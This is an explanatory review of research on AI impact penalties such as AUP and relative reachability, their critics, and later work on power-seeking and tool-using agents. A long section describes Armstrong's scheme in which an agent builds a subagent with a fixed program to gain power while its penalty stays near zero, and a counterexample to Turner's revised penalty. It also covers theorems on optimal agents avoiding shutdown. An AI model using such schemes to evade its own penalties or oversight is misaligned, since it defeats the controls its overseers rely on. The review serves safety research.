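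His gridworld again has a blue button for the task and a red one for the only auxiliary reward, but here each button gives its reward the first time any robot steps on it. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is γ^8, where γ is the discount factor, or 0.43 when γ is 0.9. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison value stays at γ^8 because a robot that does nothing stays eight moves from the button.

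For simplicity, Armstrong first penalises only gains in attainable utility. At a distance of d moves from the red button, the penalty is γ^d − γ^8 if d is less than 8, and zero otherwise. The short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one, where the robot's attainable utility would reach 0.9. If the penalty weight is high, the robot takes a winding corridor that stays at least eight moves from the red button. It reaches the blue button after 28 moves, for a reward of γ^28, or about 0.05.

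The robot can do better by assembling a subagent from parts lying next to it. The subagent walks down the short corridor in nine moves, so the reward is γ^9, or 0.39, further discounted for the time spent building. This is worthwhile as long as building takes fewer than 19 moves. When the subagent passes the red button, it is one move from pressing it, but the first robot is still eight moves away, so the first robot's attainable utility stays at γ^8 and the penalty stays at zero.

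The first robot must give up control of the subagent. If it could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, it could get the red button pressed in one move, and its attainable utility would rise to γ. So Armstrong has it assemble the subagent without legs, fix the program permanently, and attach the legs last. Under this program, the subagent does nothing until it sees that the first robot is not heading for the red button, and then does as it likes within certain limits. The penalty depends on what would happen if the first robot did head for the red button, in which case the subagent would stay still. Since the first robot never actually heads there, the subagent is free to act.

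If the subagent were going to press the red button itself, the first robot could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting, and its attainable utility would rise. The subagent therefore can't change the variables that the auxiliary rewards measure, but it can gain as much power to change them as it likes. Armstrong points out that this turns AUP into something like twenty billion questions, which limits how much a list of variables can change but not the ability to change them.

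An obvious repair is to add the subagent's power to the penalty, but then the designer has to define a subagent. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. The boulder's momentum prevents it from turning south, just as a fixed program prevents the subagent from doing so. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it chose to, but there is no clear physical distinction between the two cases.

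The stepwise baseline offers even less protection. Once the subagent exists, the first robot can do nothing forever without penalty, so only the act of building the subagent has to avoid one. Armstrong programs the subagent to wait for two turns and then act freely. During those two turns the first robot could still go straight to the red button, so activating the subagent changes nothing that the penalty measures. Inaction rollouts restore some of the limits, because the simulated and real robots then behave identically and the subagent can't tell them apart.

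### Why AUP fares worst

Subagents can help an agent become stronger than its penalty allows, but not weaker. To show this, Armstrong changes the example so that the first robot has to give its own legs to the subagent. If the robot starts 15 moves from the red button, giving up its legs reduces its attainable utility from γ^15 to zero, and a penalty on losses applies in full. The robot can avoid this by building a subagent that obeys its orders, but then it keeps its power to get the button pressed, which is what the penalty is meant to ensure.

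Armstrong's verdicts under the inaction baseline follow from this. Under twenty billion questions, an agent can build a subagent but gains nothing by it, because the penalty counts a changed variable no matter which machine changed it. Relative reachability also survives, because it is meant to keep enough states reachable, and a subagent does not help the agent lose that ability at a lower penalty. Under AUP, Armstrong says the agent can "probably" build the subagent and that doing so "mostly" neutralises the penalty. Relative reachability formally has the same weakness about excess power, but the weakness matters more for AUP because Turner intended AUP to limit power.

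Krakovna, commenting on an earlier post in the series, suspected that the stepwise baseline caused the problem and expected AUP with the inaction baseline to avoid it. The gridworld shows that changing the baseline is not enough. Penalising losses as well as gains makes the trick harder, but Armstrong thinks an agent could still do it. If the auxiliary reward were the amount of cash in his pocket, he could keep the amount low by spending it and carry a bank card so he could always get more.

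In Armstrong's most extreme case, the subagent encloses the original agent in a box and promises to obey any order it gives, but the original agent never gives one. The original agent formally keeps its abilities, and the subagent is in effect the same agent with fewer restrictions. Armstrong regards all of these cases as versions of the trick used by the robot that blocks its own movement, in which an agent lowers the penalty by restricting its own future actions.

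A real set of auxiliary rewards would impose many constraints at once, and Armstrong does not prove that an agent could always satisfy them. He argues that a human found ways around the penalty in simple cases, and that an intelligent subagent would have far more options and would only need to reduce the penalty. That seems enough to refute the claim that AUP measures power reliably, though it has little bearing on agents too limited to plan such a scheme.

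### The replies

In the comments, one reader found a flaw in Armstrong's first treatment of rollouts, which he corrected. The same reader worried about circularity, because the subagent's behaviour depends on the first robot's best move, which depends on the subagent. Armstrong answered that the first robot writes the subagent's program and can agree on a simple signal, such as starting to move towards the red button. Commenting on *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), which contains Armstrong's earlier example, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter suggested that building a powerful general subagent might use up the chance to build specialised ones. That would lower the first agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary reward and trigger a large penalty. This may well block some plans, but it depends on what the agent must give up to build the subagent, which the penalty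 does not control.

Another reader blamed the loophole on the comparison with doing nothing. Without that comparison, a subagent's achievements would count against the agent. But so would those of any human who became good at an auxiliary goal, which would give the agent a reason to stop them. The reader concluded that a robust measure would need something like our rules of responsibility, under which parents are accountable for a young child but not for an adult one. Turner rejected this, calling responsibility "a red herring", and said that simple measures already worked in complex environments. That evidence does not directly address Armstrong's point, which applies only to an agent clever enough to design another.

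Turner gave a fuller answer three days after Armstrong's summary, in a post on extending AUP to superhuman agents. He accepted that an agent could game an auxiliary reward, for example by building a machine that holds down its measured ability to survive while the agent becomes far better at its real task. He therefore dropped the auxiliary rewards and measured the agent's ability to pursue its own task reward. He argued that an agent wants power in order to do better at its task, so it can't gain that benefit without raising its measured ability.

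He made three further changes. The new penalty ignores reward the agent collects immediately, so that finishing a task does not count as gaining power. It counts only gains, because a cautious agent often has to give up opportunities. And it divides by how much the agent would lose by waiting one step, so that small gains still matter when the agent is already powerful:

λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

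V is the best task reward the agent could expect from a state, s′ is the state after its action, and s″ is the state after doing nothing. Turner tried the formula in Correction, the off-switch gridworld. The new agent left the switch alone whenever λ was above 0.125, while the earlier model-free agent had needed a λ above 1.

The revision loses much of what made AUP attractive. With no penalty for losses and no other goals to protect, the agent has no reason to avoid breaking a vase. Commenters also asked how an agent could cure cancer without becoming better able to cure cancer. One wanted evidence that some value of λ would let the agent put a strawberry on a plate without taking over, since lowering λ might switch the agent directly from doing nothing to taking over. Turner said he still had intuitions in favour of the idea but needed to think more about such cases. Nayebi's *Core Safety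 Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* later relied less on the penalty, making a version of AUP one of five separate objectives, alongside deference to people and keeping the off-switch available.

The new formula does not stop the subagent either. Armstrong sent Turner a counterexample, based on a problem first noticed by a commenter called Ofer. In it, the agent needs N turns to build a subagent that will maximise the task reward. The agent arranges that a subagent finished on time will hold itself and the agent back for one turn before starting work, while one finished a turn late will start at once. At every step, continuing to build and pausing then lead to the same expected reward, so building incurs no penalty. Afterwards the agent does nothing, which also incurs no penalty.

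Turner included the counterexample in his post as an unsolved problem and basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis of the underlying flaw. He still expected a fix, since earlier objections to AUP had concerned design choices he could change. In a footnote he conceded that this objection had survived all his other improvements, which was some, though not strong, evidence that it was harder to fix.

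## Whether impact measures would help with alignment

Armstrong's subagent objection is about whether a capable agent could get round a penalty. Other critics doubted that even a sound penalty would do much for alignment. Turner asked them for their reasons in April 2019, after reading a note by Oliver Habryka, who had recommended him for a Long-Term Future Fund grant. Habryka wrote that work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He endorsed how Turner worked but not his research direction, and would have recommended a smaller grant or none if researchers he trusted had not been enthusiastic.

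### Reasons for pessimism

Turner started the discussion with his own list of concerns. Burdensome safety measures tempt competing developers to cut corners. If many groups can build powerful AI and nobody knows how to align it, a single group that sets the penalty too low, or omits it, can cause the disaster that everyone else avoided.

Paul Christiano had raised a different concern. He expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI made the world change faster and people came to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer choose where they were going. People will also want AI to do things that have large effects, such as helping them negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and Christiano could not see in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than the intended ones. He thought low impact would matter most if people had the technology to transform the world,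 had all decided not to use it, and mainly feared doing so by accident, a situation he considered quite unlikely.

Vaniver, a LessWrong contributor, argued that the impact problem can't be solved independently of alignment, and that splitting a problem in two is progress only if the parts can be solved independently. Someone who had already solved alignment would probably use an impact measure to implement the solution, but solving impact alone would not help solve the rest. Many side effects are good, so the designer has to specify which ones count as costs. An AI told to score high on a goal and low on a cost is safe only if the designer specified both correctly. Vaniver still saw some value in the research. Relative reachability had made clear how much human judgement goes into describing the states of the world, and it might be easier to teach an AI how different two scenarios are than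 which one is better.

Daniel Filan reached a similar conclusion from physics. Any computer that does something important gives off heat, which alters the weather. The computer also changes when people do things, whom they meet and which children they have. To ignore these effects, an impact measure would need to describe the world much as people do when they judge what matters. Filan suspected that learning such a description would take about as much human input as learning values, in which case one could learn the values and skip the impact measure. He called this an impression rather than a belief.

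Wei Dai thought that what counts as a negative side effect in the real world is too complex to define easily. He noted that AUP aims only to prevent catastrophes, so an AI using it might still do plenty of ordinary damage. He argued that nobody should use such an AI to invent a better widget or advance someone's career, and that it would be worth the risk only for work that reduces the chance of a larger catastrophe.

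### Shah's three requirements

Rohin Shah had doubted since Turner's first post that one measure could be value-agnostic, prevent every catastrophe and still allow useful work. He expected that meeting the first two requirements would make an AI much less useful, and complained in March 2019 that researchers working on impact measures usually wrote little about this problem. He worried that with both relative reachability and AUP, a small penalty weight would permit catastrophes, a large one would prevent useful work, and one in between would permit some catastrophes and prevent some useful work.

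One of his examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. If people had valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that doesn't take values into account has to treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours. In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he imagined that people accept the action used to define the unit of impact, while every other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. The agent might then be unable to take any other action.

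The AlphaGo example shows that no value-agnostic measure can prevent everything people might regard as catastrophic. It is a weaker objection to Turner's narrower aim of stopping an AI from taking power, since people who keep control can still decide what to do about a Go program.

Victoria Krakovna largely accepted the argument but did not think it was fatal. She expected a value-agnostic measure to respond mostly to things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Turner replied that AUP, as he proposed it for the real world, scores an agent's ability to bring about sequences of actions and observations, so rearranging air molecules would not by itself change the penalty. Krakovna told Shah that being value-agnostic is not very important, because an impact measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a full account of human values. She thought that choosing auxiliary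 goals to cover a broad sample of what people care about might be hard, but was unlikely to be as hard as learning everything they value.

By 2021 Krakovna was more definite, agreeing with Shah on AXRP that a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. She mentioned an example of Armstrong's in which judging a side effect requires knowing what people want done with a bucket of water. Her talk slides, *Measuring side effects*, had already listed as an open question whether measuring side effects is useful at all, since an agent might learn to avoid them from human feedback.

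Turner came to share much of the pessimism about using impact measures, but he still saw value in studying them. Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, had doubted that anyone knew what an ideal impact measure would be. Turner thought the ideal was fairly clear, though there might be no clean way to achieve it. Even if there wasn't, he thought that understanding why agents seek power would help with alignment.

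Others made similar cases for the research. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests that progress might come from clearing up confused concepts. It also lists three more direct uses: limiting the damage when a roughly correct goal contains mistakes, testing an AI that might be dangerous, and restricting early AIs to small tasks. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* is pessimistic about impact measures as a solution to alignment, but suggests that a theory of impact could help check whether part of an AI system is neutral between different values.

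### Reading preferences from the state of the world

Krakovna took her example of a measure that was easier to get than full value learning from Shah's own work. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) start from the observation that people have already arranged the places where robots will work. If a fragile vase in the middle of a room is intact, the people who use the room have probably been walking round it, so a robot can infer that they care about the vase without being told.

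Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), makes this inference from a single state. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived. She is assumed to choose almost at random when her options are about equally good, and to choose the best one nearly always when it is much better. For each candidate reward function θ, the algorithm computes how likely Alice would have been to leave the world in the state s₀ that the robot observes:

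p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every history τ that ends in s₀. The algorithm picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely. The robot then maximises the reward that θ defines plus a multiple of the reward its designer specified.

This method can distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, which an impact penalty can't do. In one gridworld, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. The robot's stated task is only to reach a purple door, but it infers that Alice wants the train to run and takes the last battery to it. Relative reachability treats using up a battery as a side effect, so it can't produce this behaviour unless the task reward already includes the train.

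A robot using RLSP also went around the vase, avoided stepping on the train, and inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. It failed to avoid the vase when the vase was nowhere near Alice's route, because an intact vase is then no evidence of her preferences. Robots using the penalties did avoid that vase. When Shah and colleagues made the RLSP robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase and avoided it too.

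The train example is some evidence that RLSP can learn from the starting state without causing interference as the starting-state baseline does. A penalty on any deviation from the starting state made the robot break the train at once to keep it in one place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position because its model of the environment included the train moving by itself. This protection depends on an accurate model of how the world changes. Shah gave the example of a robot whose model leaves out dust settling on vases, so it infers that Alice wants hers dusty. A robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house may also infer that she likes having boxes in the living room.

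The gridworld robots had a perfect model of their surroundings and a hand-written list of relevant features. Without good features, the algorithm could settle on a useless reward function that gives 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other state. A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), replaced the hand-written features and the exact model with learned ones, and reproduced a specific skill in a simulated robot from one state sampled while an expert performed it. Shah meant RLSP to prevent some bad outcomes without asking people for more feedback, and never offered it as protection against catastrophe. RLSP also cannot learn preferences that people did nothing to satisfy, such as the preference for an atmosphere with oxygen in it.

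### AUP in a larger world

In the 2019 thread, Krakovna suggested that trying impact measures outside gridworlds of a few squares was the best way to find out whether her concerns were fatal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) did this with SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a large grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent moves around, creating and destroying cells. Green patterns are fragile, and the task reward ignores them. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the positions of green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

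Random reward functions like those in the earlier gridworlds would have been too hard to learn in a world with billions of states. Instead, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while an autoencoder, a type of neural network, learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and nobody designed it to relate to green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could do at this auxiliary goal, and the last 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty.

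The comparison agents included one trained on the task reward alone with PPO, a standard algorithm, and one penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO | AUP's reward compared with PPO | Simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
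| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward |

The last task is the best evidence for AUP. The simple penalty protected green cells well when little else moved, but when new cells appeared at random, its agent wandered and usually achieved nothing. AUP also penalizes changes less when the agent can easily reverse them, which may be why its agent earned more reward than the simple penalty's agent on every task.

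The size of the benefit is less certain. In separate runs on the first task that varied the settings, AUP with its default settings kept 98% of PPO's reward but still had just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Basing the auxiliary reward on a random projection of the agent's view, instead of the autoencoder, worked well only on the last task. Turner and colleagues suggest that one auxiliary reward can be enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once. Using four or eight gave worse results, which they could not explain. When the penalty weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

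In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues trained and scored the agents on the same environments, but some versions of AUP still reduced side effects when every episode took place in a new environment. They had not tested AUP where the agent cannot see everything relevant, cannot choose to do nothing, or has distant effects that do not change its own auxiliary values. The penalty also does not prevent serious mistakes during training. The experiments suggest that a chaotic world need not paralyse an AUP agent. They provide much less evidence about Shah's or Filan's concerns, because the test world contains no people and is already divided into coloured cells.

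### What the penalty leaves unspecified

Lindner and colleagues thought impact penalties were promising but argued that each part of the design had a serious unsolved problem. Besides objecting to the baselines, they argued that the size of a change is too weak a guide to whether it is bad. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces a little poison, so the AI prefers the second. Raising the penalty weight makes the AI shut the plant down, and lowering it doesn't fix the problem.

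AUP would not penalise waste by weight alone, and might penalise the poison more if it closed off more of the agent's options. But a poison that harms people may have no effect on what the agent can do. Designers can choose auxiliary goals that reflect the harm, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this brings back the original problem of specifying what people value. Their most practical suggestion was for the AI to ask its designer what to do when the penalty is high. A false alarm would then do much less harm, although someone would still have to be available to answer.

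*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* later assessed three methods, including relative reachability, against three requirements. A method should offer guarantees, work in chaotic worlds the agent can only partly see, and still allow large effects when they are necessary. None of the methods met all three requirements.

### From impact to power, and from reward to behaviour

AUP rests on the claim that agents with many different goals tend to seek power. Turner and several co-authors went on to prove theorems about this claim for optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and the agent will stay for good in whichever room it chooses. If each room's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution, the best room is behind the second door three times out of four. The theorems extend this counting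 argument to a broad class of environments in which one choice leaves more options open than another. Being switched off usually leaves very few options, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it. By the same reasoning, most optimal policies avoid breaking a vase. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the SafeLife work as a chapter.

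The theorems concern agents that maximise a given reward perfectly, and Turner later doubted that trained systems resemble them. Notices on his AUP posts now warn that treating reward as specifying an agent's goals is a misconception. During training, reward determines how the learning algorithm changes a neural network. The resulting system need not have getting reward or avoiding a penalty as a goal, nor anything else that happened to accompany them.

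The SafeLife results still hold under this view, since they describe what trained agents did. The argument that AUP could restrain a superintelligence is more doubtful, because it depends on the assumption that the agent weighs its task against the penalty. Armstrong's subagent objection depends on the same assumption, so both sides may have been arguing about a kind of agent that ordinary training does not produce.

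### Agents that use tools

In 2025, Nayebi proposed a framework with five objectives for an AI that accepts correction, using AUP to limit its impact. Limiting impact ranks fourth, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and ahead of doing the task. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that, in a one-round game, an AI following the best policy always waits for human approval.

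For each auxiliary function, Nayebi's penalty compares the value the agent expects before acting with the value it expects afterwards, whereas Turner's compared how well the agent could do from then on. Nayebi's version measures ability only if designers choose auxiliary functions that express it, such as whether the off-switch works. It also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. In a world that changes by itself, the agent would be penalised for events it did not cause, and would again have an incentive to interfere with them.

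Nayebi also gives a guarantee for agents that act over many rounds, but its conditions are very restrictive. Three safety margins must each exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is at least the sum of the four safety weights. One of the margins is smaller than the weight on the impact penalty, the smallest of the four weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that a reward one round away counts for less than a ninth as much as an immediate one. With γ that low, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra round.

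The framework deals with subagents by requiring every agent the AI creates to inherit the same five objectives. This works only if creating an agent is a recognisable action, and Armstrong's boulder example gives reason to doubt that it is.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces its Q-values with scores from evaluators that oversee the agent.

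Much of the current work on side effects in language models doesn't use a general measure of impact. These models now send emails, delete files and place orders through software tools, so researchers can label the tools whose effects are permanent. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites Krakovna's work as one origin of the concern about side effects. It marks each tool as a pure calculation, a read, a correctable write or a destructive action, and requires the model to get the user's confirmation before anything destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't undo it once the recipient has read it, even though it adds only one item to a mailbox.

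Such labels are not value-agnostic, but they are far easier to write than a full account of human values, which was Krakovna's test for a worthwhile measure. However, they cover only the effects that somebody thought to label. Kovalenko and Redchych found that a small model could learn to act safely with the tools it had trained on. If it never saw the labels, it associated asking for confirmation with particular tool names, and asked much less often when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.
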